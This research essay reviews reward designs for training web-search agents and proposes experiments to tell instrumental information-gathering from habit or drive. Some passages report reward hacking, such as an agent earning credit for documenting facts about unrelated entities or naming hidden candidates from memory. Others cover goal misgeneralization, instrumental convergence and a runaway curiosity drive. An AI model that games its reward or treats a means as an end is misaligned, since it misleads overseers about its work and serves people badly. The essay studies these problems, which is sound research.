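The usual test for long searches is OpenAI's BrowseComp. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes it as 1,266 questions on subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics. Human trainers wrote them to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. The benchmark's developers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions.

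Questions in this style identify their target by a combination of vague clues. *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent had to find an employee of a consultancy with offices across Europe and Asia. The person specialised in software for medical technology, held a foundation certificate in software architecture and sat on a conference committee. Each clue fits many people, so the agent has to find candidates and check them one by one.

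BrowseComp takes many more steps than the earlier question sets. The 8-billion-parameter agents that Wu and colleagues trained averaged about 38 turns per question on BrowseComp. They averaged about 15 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 7 to 8 on FRAMES, Google's test of factual accuracy and reasoning.

BrowseComp still tests a narrow kind of research, because every question has one short answer. An agent can therefore be rewarded for correctness alone, which would be much harder with a written report.

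### SSPO, which adjusts the penalty for each step

SSPO, the method Wu and colleagues propose, changes only how training treats failed rollouts. Plain GRPO penalizes every step of a failed rollout equally, including the good ones. This wastes a lot of information because failures tend to be long. In the demonstrations the researchers collected, failed attempts averaged 65.5 tool calls and successful ones averaged 20.5.

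To tell good steps from bad ones, the training method first has another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, search the web for evidence supporting the correct answer to each training question, which yields about five short snippets per question. After a failed rollout, the software gives a copy of the agent the question, the snippets and the wrong answer. It then calculates how likely the copy would have been to take each step the agent took, without having the copy write anything.

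A step here is everything the agent wrote in one turn, both reasoning and query. Let $P_S$ be the probability that the agent gave to the step, and $P_T$ the probability that the informed copy gives to it. If the rollout's advantage is negative, as it usually is after a failure, the software multiplies it by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{P_S}{P_T},\ 1+\epsilon\right)$$

with ε at 0.2. Suppose the advantage is −0.8. If the copy finds a step twice as likely as the agent did, the weight is 0.5 and the step gets −0.4. If the copy finds it half as likely, the ratio is 2, the limit reduces this to 1.2, and the step gets −0.96.

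Real weights are probably more extreme, because a step's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If a step has 200 tokens and the copy gives each one a 1% higher probability, the weight is only about 0.14. So SSPO can almost cancel the penalty for a step but can increase it by at most a fifth.

SSPO never rewards the agent for a search, so it isn't strictly a step-level reward. An agent can't raise its score by searching more, as it could under some of the schemes that reward confidence. SSPO doesn't help when every rollout in a group scores the same, because the advantage is then zero and multiplying it changes nothing. Wu and colleagues replace such groups with copies of more informative ones.

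The table shows accuracy in percent, with the average number of turns in brackets. All three agents are based on Qwen3-8B. The GRPO baseline's reward is nearly outcome-only, with 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for correct format.

| Agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.7 (37.7) | 44.8 (14.9) | 67.2 (7.2) |
| GRPO | 13.6 (38.0) | 47.3 (14.5) | 69.8 (7.6) |
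| SSPO | 15.7 (39.4) | 49.3 (14.5) | 73.0 (7.7) |

SSPO roughly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning on all three tests, and its advantage on BrowseComp is larger than random variation in test scores should produce. With four attempts at each of 1,266 questions, the score difference between two equally good agents would have a standard error of at most 0.7 points. That estimate leaves out variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues report that SSPO after 100 updates matched or beat GRPO after 200, while adding only about 5% to the time per update.

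Their shorter experiments, which lasted 50 updates and used part of BrowseComp, help explain the gain. The agent scored 12.8% with GRPO and 14.5% with SSPO. Using a separate weight for every token, instead of one weight per step, gave 11.8%. Without the evidence snippets, SSPO scored 12.4%, so the informed copy needs useful information about the search, not just the fact that the answer was wrong.

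Training the agent to imitate the informed copy directly also gave 11.8%, and the average attempt took 30.9 turns, down from 36.1 with GRPO. The copy is a bad example because it has little need to search. When Wu and colleagues let the model answer 50 training questions with the snippets in view, it averaged 3.5 turns, compared with 17.7 without them. Search-E1's agent likewise learned to stop early when it imitated a copy that could see the whole rollout.

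The steps that SSPO penalised less tended to contain fewer queries. In the consultancy example, it reduced the penalty for a single query about one named employee and increased it for a batch of four overlapping queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the informed copy favours focused verification. That may be right, but the copy might also have assigned the single query a high probability because its snippets mentioned that employee.

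### What the demonstrations had taught

The table shows that the agent already averaged 37.7 turns on BrowseComp before reinforcement learning, and that neither reward changed this average much. The agent had learned to search at length from about 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

Wu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because it searches so much. It averaged 18.1 tool calls, compared with 5.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 4.9 for GLM-4.6 on the same questions. They explain that the strongest models can often narrow down the candidates from memory and search only to check them, whereas GPT-OSS-120B has less knowledge of some subjects and has to look things up. They considered its approach more suitable for a small model that also lacks this knowledge. The demonstrations therefore taught the student a way of searching that suited GPT-OSS-120B, but not necessarily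 when that way of searching was needed.

Demonstrations can also matter as much as the reward. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size, was trained on 13,000 demonstrations before its developers began rewarding its final answers. Its published scores average 47.1% over the same three tests, slightly above SSPO's 46.0%. The two agents used different training questions and software, so this doesn't show that SSPO is unnecessary, but an agent can evidently reach that level without a finer reward.

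### Partial credit for failed attempts

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the groups that SSPO can't use. Developers often make hard training questions by replacing the names in simple ones with descriptions. For example, "Who was the director of *Titanic*?" becomes a question about the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Academy Award for *The Revenant*. The software that writes the question has the hidden names, Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic*, but developers usually throw them away.

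E-GRPO, the method in this paper, uses them for partial credit. A correct rollout earns 1. A wrong one earns

$$0.3\times\frac{\text{share of hidden names it mentions}}{\text{highest share in its group}}$$

A rollout that finds DiCaprio but not *Titanic* and answers wrongly earns 0.15 if another rollout in its group found both names, while one that finds neither earns 0. Training can therefore favour the rollouts that found more of the names, even when every answer in the group is wrong.

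There is some evidence that these names track progress. When Zhao and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question from an existing agent, correct rollouts mentioned more of the hidden names than failed ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. But the software looks for the names in the agent's reasoning, not in the pages it retrieved, so an agent could earn the credit by naming likely candidates from memory. Zhao and colleagues also found that E-GRPO's agent made fewer tool calls than GRPO's while mentioning more of the names. They interpret this as more efficient searching, which is plausible because the agent's accuracy also rose.

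The choice of weight matters a good deal. On BrowseComp, the 7B agent scored 6.3% with no partial credit, 7.2% with a weight of 0.1, 9.3% with 0.3, and 6.3% again with 0.5. Since the recommended weight, 0.3, is also the one that did best on the reported tests, the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

ARBOR uses another language model to judge rollouts by written criteria, which gives failed groups a signal without needing hidden names. Liu and colleagues have that model draft criteria by comparing successful and failed rollouts of the same question. The software keeps a draft only if it separates the rollouts and favors those with better answers. It then merges recurring drafts into general criteria for use on other questions, and drops any that stop being informative. One of the most used criteria is about stopping once the evidence is sufficient and sources agree.

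Every rollout was wrong in 14% to 15% of ARBOR's training groups, and in more than half of these groups the criteria gave the rollouts different scores. GRPO's normalisation magnifies even small differences in score, as it did with SAAS's search penalty. The judge's scores alone determine what the agent learns from these groups, so a poor criterion could seriously harm training.

Reusing criteria made the method more reliable. With a 14B model, fixed criteria written separately for each question left accuracy 4.1 points below plain GRPO, while ARBOR finished 2.0 points above it. Liu and colleagues tested ARBOR only on the short multi-hop question sets. Long tasks should produce more groups in which every rollout fails, which would give ARBOR more opportunities to help, but a judge would also have to compare much longer and messier rollouts.

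### Correct answers reached by shortcut

An outcome-only reward also gives a correct guess as much credit as a researched answer. An agent can answer the *Titanic* question correctly by guessing that a question about a 1997 film probably means *Titanic*, without checking who won the award. Zhang, Lv and colleagues designed a reward that gives such an answer less credit, and presented it in *Chaining the Evidence* at the ACL conference in July 2026.

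Their reward, CaRR, starts by having a language model split each training question into single facts. For the *Titanic* question, these would be that a certain actor won the award for *The Revenant*, that he starred in a certain 1997 film, and that a certain person directed it. A fact counts only if the agent's final response names everyone and everything involved, the web pages it cites support the fact, and the fact connects to the answer through other supported facts. The training method, C-GRPO, then gives each rollout

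$$R = R_o\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{R}_r)$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share in the group. If one agent documents all three facts and another only that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, both are right, but the first earns 1 and the second 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent documented it.

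Zhang and colleagues trained agents with up to 64,000 tokens of text per attempt, then tested them with that limit and with 128,000. These are the BrowseComp scores, in percent, for their 30B model:

| Agent | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| C-GRPO | 17.9 | 24.8 |

GRPO helped within the limit used in training, but raising that limit then helped the agent little, and at the higher limit it did slightly worse than it had before reinforcement learning. During training, its tool calls fell, rose slightly and then kept falling, whereas with C-GRPO they fell at first but then kept increasing. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent trained with GRPO tended to pick an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others.

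They blame the outcome reward for the shortcuts. The length limit probably contributed too, because a rollout that hit the limit scored 0, which penalized long searches even when they were going well. The additional searching under C-GRPO is unsurprising, since that reward gives credit for documented evidence, and an agent that already knows the answer must still look up the supporting facts to earn the full reward.

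C-GRPO, which trains the agent to document its answers, improved documentation modestly. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved, the C-GRPO agent supported 5.2 facts and connected them to the answer, out of an average of 10.1, compared with 4.0 for the GRPO agent and 4.5 before reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, the agent learned to collect credit for facts about unrelated people and things.

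C-GRPO and E-GRPO treat failed rollouts differently. When Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for documented facts, the 4B agent scored below one trained with plain GRPO on all four of their tests. They explain that when few rollouts in a group are correct, a wrong one with partial credit can get a positive advantage, so training reinforces it. E-GRPO's developers consider this effect useful because it preserves good steps from near misses.

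Zhang and colleagues also retrained E-GRPO. It scored below plain GRPO on BrowseComp at both model sizes, but mostly above it on GAIA and on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search tasks. This is useful as a test by people who did not design E-GRPO, but it isn't a neutral replication, because they have a competing method and used different training questions and models.

### Large agents trained on the final answer

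Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp with the same limit of 128,000 tokens. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for format. The agent can make up to 128 tool calls per task. It has 30.5 billion parameters and comes from the same model family as the 30B agents above.

Its developers dealt with the weaknesses of an outcome-only reward by other means. They dropped questions that the model always or never answered correctly, and kept adding moderately difficult ones as it improved. They also excluded some failed rollouts from the updates, such as those that reached the length limit before answering. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the average response grew steadily longer during training. The opposite happened to the GRPO agent that took shortcuts, so an outcome-only reward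 does not always shorten long searches, though response length is only a rough guide to the amount of searching.

The Tongyi model had learned a great deal about research before reinforcement learning began. Its developers first continued its basic training on large amounts of generated material showing how to plan, reason about search results and choose between possible next steps. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that without this extra training, a general model has to learn many new behaviours while also learning to match expert demonstrations, and that the two aims conflict. The developers then trained the model on successful attempts by other strong open models.

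*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* says that the first of these stages gives the model a bias towards acting as an agent, and that agentic intelligence "emerges" from carefully chosen training environments. If "emerges" means that nobody taught the behaviour directly, the word doesn't fit the searching itself, because the model had seen many examples of long searches before it received its first reward for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to search better or for longer, but it didn't teach the model to start searching.

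The agent in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) averages 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, "almost entirely" through end-to-end reinforcement learning. This gain is far larger than in any of the smaller experiments and is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than refine what a model learned from demonstrations, although a higher exam score doesn't show which behaviours were new. "End-to-end" means that the agent was trained on whole attempts, which does not by itself mean that only the final answer earned a reward.

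### Do longer tasks favour finer rewards?

The table lists the BrowseComp comparisons between an outcome-based reward and a finer-grained one. The figures for C-GRPO and the retrained version of E-GRPO use the 128,000-token limit.

| Method and model | Outcome reward (%) | Finer method (%) | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSPO, 8B | 13.6 | 15.7 | Its developers |
| E-GRPO, 7B | 6.3 | 9.3 | Its developers |
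| E-GRPO, 30B | 12.3 | 12.9 | Its developers |
| E-GRPO, 4B | 14.7 | 14.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| E-GRPO, 30B | 18.9 | 18.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| C-GRPO, 4B | 14.7 | 17.5 | Its developers |
| C-GRPO, 30B | 18.9 | 24.8 | Its developers |

Every reported gain comes from the method's own developers, and the one outside test found no gain. This can happen without developers doing anything improper, because they tune their own method more carefully than the baseline and are less likely to publish a method that failed. The same caution applies to Tongyi DeepResearch, whose developers reported its score themselves, although they were not comparing rewards.

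These results still favour finer feedback somewhat more than the results on short questions did. C-GRPO's gain of 5.9 points with the 30B model is too large to be chance in the test, and SSPO's shorter experiments show that its gain depends on the content of the evidence snippets. However, only SSPO treats the steps of a rollout differently from one another. E-GRPO and C-GRPO, like ARBOR, give the whole rollout one score, so their gains are evidence for making the final score more informative, not for rewarding each search separately.

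All these experiments were also small. SSPO used about 6,000 questions for reinforcement learning, C-GRPO 2,234 and E-GRPO 1,000. A method that learns more from each rollout helps most when rollouts are few, and its advantage could shrink with more training, better questions or better demonstrations. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% and C-GRPO 24.8%, a gap more than three times C-GRPO's gain over GRPO. The two agents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their rewards, but the size of the gap suggests that earlier training and data currently matter more than the choice of reward. Tongyi's developers similarly concluded that good data and a stable training environment mattered more in their own work than the choice of algorithm.

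## Whether unrewarded gathering is better evidence of an instrumental habit

If an agent learns to search without being rewarded for searching, that is somewhat better evidence that agents learn to gather information as a means to other goals, but not better evidence of a habit. To test for a habit, researchers have to make searching useless after training and see whether the agent keeps doing it, which they have rarely done.

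The table compares the main cases. The last column lists what later tests found about when the agent searched.

| Case | What earned reward | Prompt or format | Searching during training | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Correct answer | Suggested searching when knowledge was lacking | Increased | 7B agent searched on 82.8% of questions it could answer from memory |
| Same method, random passages | Correct answer | No search required | Soon stopped | None with a working engine |
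| ReSearch | Correct answer, with a little for format | Offered a search tool "if needed" | Increased | None with useless searches |
| R1-Searcher | At first any search, later the answer | Strict format rules | Did not start without the search reward | None with useless searches |
| StepSearch | Answer and retrieval of gold documents | Required a search | Useful searches earned reward, repeats lost it | 7B agent searched on 99.9% of questions it could answer from memory |
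| IGPO, Qwen3-8B | Answer and rising confidence | Required answers based on retrieved information | Settled at about three searches | Still made three when the limit was raised |
| Outcome-trained agents in *SAAS* | Answer | No penalty for searching | In almost every rollout by step 50 | Searched on every question they could answer from memory |

Agents trained without a search reward stopped searching when their engine returned random passages, which is the best evidence that searching depends on its usefulness. The best evidence that searching is a fixed routine comes from an IGPO agent, which was trained with a search reward. But the agents were given different tests, so these results don't show that the reward caused the difference.

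Search counts favour the rewarded agent in one respect. When Tang and colleagues tested 7B agents on seven question sets, Search-R1 averaged 1.20 searches on single-hop questions and 1.29 on multi-hop ones. StepSearch, the rewarded agent, averaged 1.21 and 2.05, so it adjusted its searching to the type of question much more. One would expect this from an agent that searches as much as it needs to, but also from one that had learned to collect gold documents, since multi-hop questions have more of them.

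### How much the missing reward adds

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that agents trained for some other goal tend to learn to gather information as a means to that goal. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability if the tendency exists | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio |
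|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches, with a reward for searching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Agent searches, without such a reward | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Agent searches without such a reward, but the prompt suggests it | 0.9 | 0.7 | About 1.3 |

If developers reward an agent for searching, they should expect it to search whether or not it has an instrumental habit of gathering information, so its searching isn't evidence for or against the habit. Without the reward, an agent that lacks the habit is less likely to search, so someone who thought the habit 50% likely should raise that to 75% after seeing the agent search. But if the prompt introduces a search engine and suggests when to use it, a model that merely follows instructions would probably search too, and the same person should only go from 50% to about 56%.

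The prompts in Search-R1, ReSearch and ZeroSearch all included some such suggestion. Three independent experiments, each with a ratio of 1.3, would have a combined ratio of about 2.1, but these three used similar prompts and mostly started from Qwen models, so together they are weaker evidence than that.

Changing how useful the search engine is gives stronger evidence. Suppose an agent that learned searching as a means has a 0.7 probability of searching when the engine is good and stopping when it is useless, while an agent that didn't has a 0.1 probability of doing so. The likelihood ratio would be 7, even with the suggestion in the prompt. With numbers like these, the absence of a search reward is a fairly minor part of the case for instrumental gathering.

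### Exploring without a reward for exploring

Experiments with simpler tasks help us judge whether unrewarded gathering should be surprising. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested whether an agent would learn to explore if it was rewarded only for succeeding. One task had three slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. After each episode, the software replaced the machines with probability 1/n, so each set lasted n episodes on average. The agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, saw its recent choices and winnings, estimated the value of each machine and picked the machine with the highest estimate.

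Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that knows the best machine. When n was 30, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to 0.51, 0.33 and 0.04 when n was 10, 3 and 1. When its memory was cut to 32 tokens, it scored about zero even with n at 30. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge without a reward of its own, but disappears if the environment doesn't repeat or the agent can't remember.

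The slot machine scores support only part of this. If every choice involves new machines, or the agent forgets what it learned, exploring can't help it later, so it will score about zero whether it explores or not. An agent that kept exploring pointlessly would get about the same score as one that had stopped, so the scores can't distinguish a habit from instrumental gathering.

Another result casts more doubt on the inference that an agent that gathers information without reward has learned to use it as a means. In one version, Rentschler and Roberts gave the agent no credit in training for what its choices earned in later episodes, so it had no incentive to gather information for later use. It still varied its choices at first and settled down as it gained experience, and it scored about as well. They suggest that its value estimates vary with the details of its history, which makes it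 try different machines much as Thompson sampling would, though they acknowledge that no established theory supports this mechanism. Still, an agent can apparently gather useful information without having learned that information is useful. This is a reason to set the probability of unrewarded gathering in an agent without the instrumental tendency above 0.3.

Credit for later episodes mattered more in a grid maze with a hidden goal, where it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. In some trials the agent found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, as an instrumental explorer should. But all the training data came from random actions, so the agent had plenty of exploration to learn from, much as a prompt gives an agent the idea of searching.

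Agents also may not learn to explore without being rewarded for it. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) found that agents trained on total reward can get stuck without exploring when exploration means giving up reward early on. Its method avoids this by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. Search agents rarely face this tradeoff, because under an outcome-only reward an extra query usually loses them nothing. We can therefore learn little from their searching about whether agents would learn to gather information when doing so means giving up reward.

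### Both kinds of training reinforce queries

One objection is that "unrewarded" searching is rewarded indirectly. When a rollout ends in a correct answer, GRPO makes every query in it more likely, just as it would if the query had earned a bonus. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes the same process in agents that explore in one episode and use what they found in later ones, with the returns from the later episodes determining how much credit the exploration gets.

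In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is best understood as strengthening whatever thinking and behaviour led to it, not as the thing a trained agent wants. If a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the agent's ways of recognising and moving rubbish, but doesn't automatically make it want the button pressed. On this view, queries become more likely in a similar way whether the reward is for the answer or for the search.

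The objection is right about how the updates work, but the two rewards differ in when they reinforce a query. Suppose searching has no effect on whether the agent answers correctly. Under an outcome-only reward, rollouts with and without searches score the same on average, so training doesn't consistently favour searching. If each rollout with a search earns an extra 0.5, as in R1-Searcher's first stage, training favours searching anyway. So if an agent trained with an outcome-only reward searches, searching probably helped during training, but we can't infer this for an agent that was rewarded for searching.

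Turner's argument limits what follows from this. If searching nearly always accompanies correct answers in training, then training selects for searching about as strongly as for answering. An agent could learn simply to search when it sees a question, without judging whether searching helps. Likewise, a StepSearch agent needn't want gold documents just because finding them earned reward.

Turner says his essay is about methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and much of the training described here uses such methods. He also says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for every search agent in the table.

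### What a language model brings with it

Pretraining data includes a great deal of text in which people look things up, and many instruct models are also trained to use tools. Searching could therefore come mostly from this earlier training, with the answer reward only making it more frequent.

Earlier training can lead a model to pursue a means that has no use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that moved around small grid worlds with its goal stated in the prompt. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but a key-like object also influenced its behaviour in a version where the object served no purpose. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and didn't consistently suppress that association in favour of the goal in its prompt.

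The same thing could happen with a search box. If a trained agent kept searching after it had the answer, researchers might conclude that reinforcement learning had given it a habit, even if the untrained model would have done the same. They can check this by giving both models the same test and seeing whether the trained agent does this more often.

This objection weakens the evidence without eliminating it. Earlier training can explain why an agent starts to search, but it doesn't easily explain why agents trained from the same model later searched different amounts depending on the quality of their search engine. That difference had to come from reinforcement learning.

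### A means can outlast its use

A harder objection to answer is that evidence of instrumental gathering isn't evidence of a habit or a drive. Under all three explanations, an agent would search often on ordinary questions, perhaps with a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio between any two explanations is then 1, so the agent's searching during training can't distinguish them.

A maze experiment shows that an agent can learn to pursue a means without being rewarded for it. In the Keys and Chests environment of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio. According to the paper, the agent then collected as many keys as possible and only sometimes visited chests. The paper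 suggests that the agent may have learned to go for keys because they were a more frequent sign of progress than chests.

Searching resembles collecting keys in that, on each question that needs a search, the agent has to search before it can earn a reward. However, the maze agent learned everything from its rewards, without a language model's prior knowledge or any instructions that might explain when keys are useful. Its behavior shows that an agent can keep doing something unrewarded after it stops being useful, but it doesn't show that a search agent will keep searching when searches no longer help.

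*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same maze and shows why such an attachment is hard to detect. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that values only chests, because it collects keys a little too early but still opens chests. The two agents clearly differ only in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where the one that values keys makes long detours for keys it can't use.

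Most questions in the standard sets are like levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. The agent needs information to answer them, so an agent with a habit of searching and an agent with good judgement will both search. Questions that the agent can already answer help more to distinguish the two, but even then an agent with good judgement might search to check its answer.

Varied training may prevent this kind of attachment. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent collected apples and could also pick up shields against monsters. After training only on 25-step episodes, it collected more shields and fewer apples in longer episodes than an agent trained on longer episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then encountered situations with no monsters left. By analogy, a search agent should be less likely to form a habit of searching if it often encounters questions where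 searching is useless and loses something by searching. Most of the agents in the table had no such experience.

### When rewarded searching would be better evidence

Researchers looking for a drive to seek information for its own sake may do better to start with agents rewarded for searching. Developers have trained these agents to seek information whether or not it leads to a correct answer, so it would be less surprising if they developed such a drive. Finding it in them would be little evidence about whether agents acquire such drives without being rewarded for them.

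Steven Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, distinguishes the two routes for curiosity. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on principles like the brain's, where AGI means AI that could learn and do most things people can. He thinks such a system would probably need a curiosity reward early on, when it knows nothing and can't yet tell what will be useful. Later it could seek surprises because it had learned that they help with, say, inventing a better solar cell. Developers could then switch the curiosity reward off. Byrnes calls any such built-in reward a "drive", a broader use of the word than the one here.

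R1-Searcher's training was similar, on a small scale. The agent kept searching after its developers dropped the search reward, but by then searching also improved its answers. To show that the agent had a drive to search, the developers would have had to remove both the search reward and the usefulness of searching.

In *The technical alignment problem*, a later part of the series, Byrnes says he considers a lasting curiosity reward dangerous. A system curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He expects that developers could switch the reward off in time and that doing so would even improve the system's abilities, but that they might have to find the right moment by trial and error.

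He also points out that if developers build in self-preservation as a goal of its own, the resulting behaviour isn't an example of instrumental convergence, even if it looks the same as behaviour that is. Similarly, a StepSearch agent that kept searching to its own detriment would be evidence that rewards can create drives, but not that information-gathering arises from other goals.

Such a drive could do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she chooses vegetables, she may like the taste, or she may prefer ice cream but want to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes one reason for the other will help her badly. The paper constructs a simple example in which treating a means as an end leads to highly undesirable outcomes, but it doesn't show how often the mistake would be this serious.

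However, much investigation doesn't require a drive. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could investigate new things without anything like human curiosity. A capable agent might search thoroughly just because it had worked out that doing so was worthwhile.

To test whether a search habit is instrumental, it is better to keep the agent's weights fixed and change its situation. Continued searching after training isn't enough evidence, because no agent receives training rewards in ordinary use, so every rewarded search habit continues without its reward in that sense. Further training without the reward isn't a clean test either. If every rollout in a GRPO group makes the same number of searches, searching may persist simply because there are no rollouts without searches for comparison.

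### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists have long had to distinguish habits from actions that an animal takes to get a particular result. They mostly use two tests, and *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard form of each.

Outcome devaluation makes the reward less attractive after training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to deliver, so the drink's value still affected their pressing. An animal with a habit would press about as often in both tests.

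The lever delivers nothing during these tests. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that this prevents the animal from learning something new about the lever, because new learning would make it impossible to tell what the animal had learned before.

Contingency degradation leaves the reward attractive but breaks its connection to the action. An animal that has learned to press a lever for food now gets the food whether or not it presses. If it presses less, it had presumably been pressing because that produced food. In some versions, pressing prevents the food from arriving.

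These tests can also miss habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report one such failure in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five unsuccessful attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory. A search agent that stops when searching becomes useless might therefore have no habit, or the test might be too weak to detect one. To check that their test can detect a habit, researchers would need to include an agent that they had deliberately trained to search every time.

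### Testing a search agent

Giving the agent a reliable answer in the prompt is the closest equivalent to feeding the mouse beforehand, because the agent already has what a search would provide. The prompt must make clear that the answer is correct and must not require evidence from a search. Otherwise, a careful agent would have good reason to search.

Disabling the search engine after training is closer to contingency degradation. Researchers could have every query return random passages and tell the agent so. If they don't tell it, even an agent with good judgement should search at least once. The most useful measure is whether the agent makes a first query, because it decides that before seeing any results. After that, it can adapt to what it has just read, even with its weights fixed.

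Researchers can also state a penalty for each search in the prompt. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between two candidate answers, a search was worth 0.4, so the agent should search if the penalty is 0.2 and answer at once if it is 0.5. As the penalty rose, an agent with good judgement would first stop searching on the questions where it was most confident.

Testing an agent on a new subject, such as the records of an invented company, helps to separate a habit, which depends on familiar cues, from a drive, which should carry over. Removing the suggestion to search, while keeping a neutral description of the tool, would show how much of the behaviour depends on that suggestion.

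| Change | Instrumental gathering | Habit | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a reliable answer | Stops | Continues on familiar questions | Continues |
| Disable the engine and say so | Stops | Continues, at least at first | Continues, or tries other sources |
| Charge for searches | Continues only where worth the price | Changes little | Continues at a loss |
| Move to a new subject | Searches where useful | Weakens, even where useful | Continues, even where useless |
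| Remove the suggestion to search | Continues where useful | Depends on whether the suggestion was the cue | Continues |

No single row of the table is decisive. An agent might ignore the price of a search out of habit, or because it is a small model that doesn't understand the arithmetic. Asking it separately whether a search is worth the price would help distinguish these explanations. Removing the suggestion is the least informative test, because all three kinds of agent might keep searching.

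*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes a procedure with a useful control. People learned to avoid electric shocks to both wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told them so. Someone without a habit should stop responding to the warning for that wrist but still respond to the one for the other. Experimenters could likewise give a search agent two tools, perhaps one for Wikipedia and one for a film database, and disable only one. An agent that stopped using both might just have misinterpreted the new instructions.

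### One matched experiment

A single experiment could compare rewarded and unrewarded searching directly. All the agents would start from the same model and train with the same algorithm, questions and search engine, and none would lose reward simply for answering without a search. Only the reward and the prompt would vary. There would be four rewards:

- the correct answer alone
- the correct answer, plus StepSearch's coverage of gold documents
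- the same, but with the coverage reward subtracted when the agent answers, which the shaping theorem says leaves the best policy unchanged
- the correct answer, plus a fixed bonus for every search, to create an agent that should fail the tests

Half the agents would train with a prompt that suggests searching, and half with one that only describes the tool. Five training runs for each combination would make 40 in total. That is large but realistic, since all the experiments in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* took about 100 runs. Repeating the runs matters because search counts have varied a great deal between similar set-ups. If the agents with the neutral prompt never began to search, that would help show how much the suggestion contributes.

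After training, the researchers would fix the weights and have each agent attempt questions repeatedly with the search engine switched off, to select those it can't answer without searching. Each question would appear in two versions, one with a reliable answer and one with an irrelevant note of the same length. Both prompts would state that each search deducts 0.2 points. Half the questions would resemble the training questions, and half would come from the invented company.

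Let v be the share of rollouts that begin with a search when searching is useful, and u the share when the answer is already there. A simple measure of how far searching depends on its usefulness is

$$S = 1-\frac{u}{v}$$

The measure is 1 if the agent stops searching completely and 0 if it searches just as often. The following percentages are invented, but they show why the experiment needs both kinds of question.

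| Explanation | Familiar, useful | Familiar, useless | New, useful | New, useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gathering | 95 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Habit | 95 | 85 | 40 | 20 |
| Drive | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 |

On familiar questions, S is about 0.95 for instrumental gathering, 0.11 for a habit and 0.05 for a drive. This separates instrumental gathering from the other two, but the small gap between a habit and a drive would be easy to miss. The new questions separate a habit from a drive, because the agent with a habit searches much less on them, even when it should search, and the agent with a drive searches almost every time.

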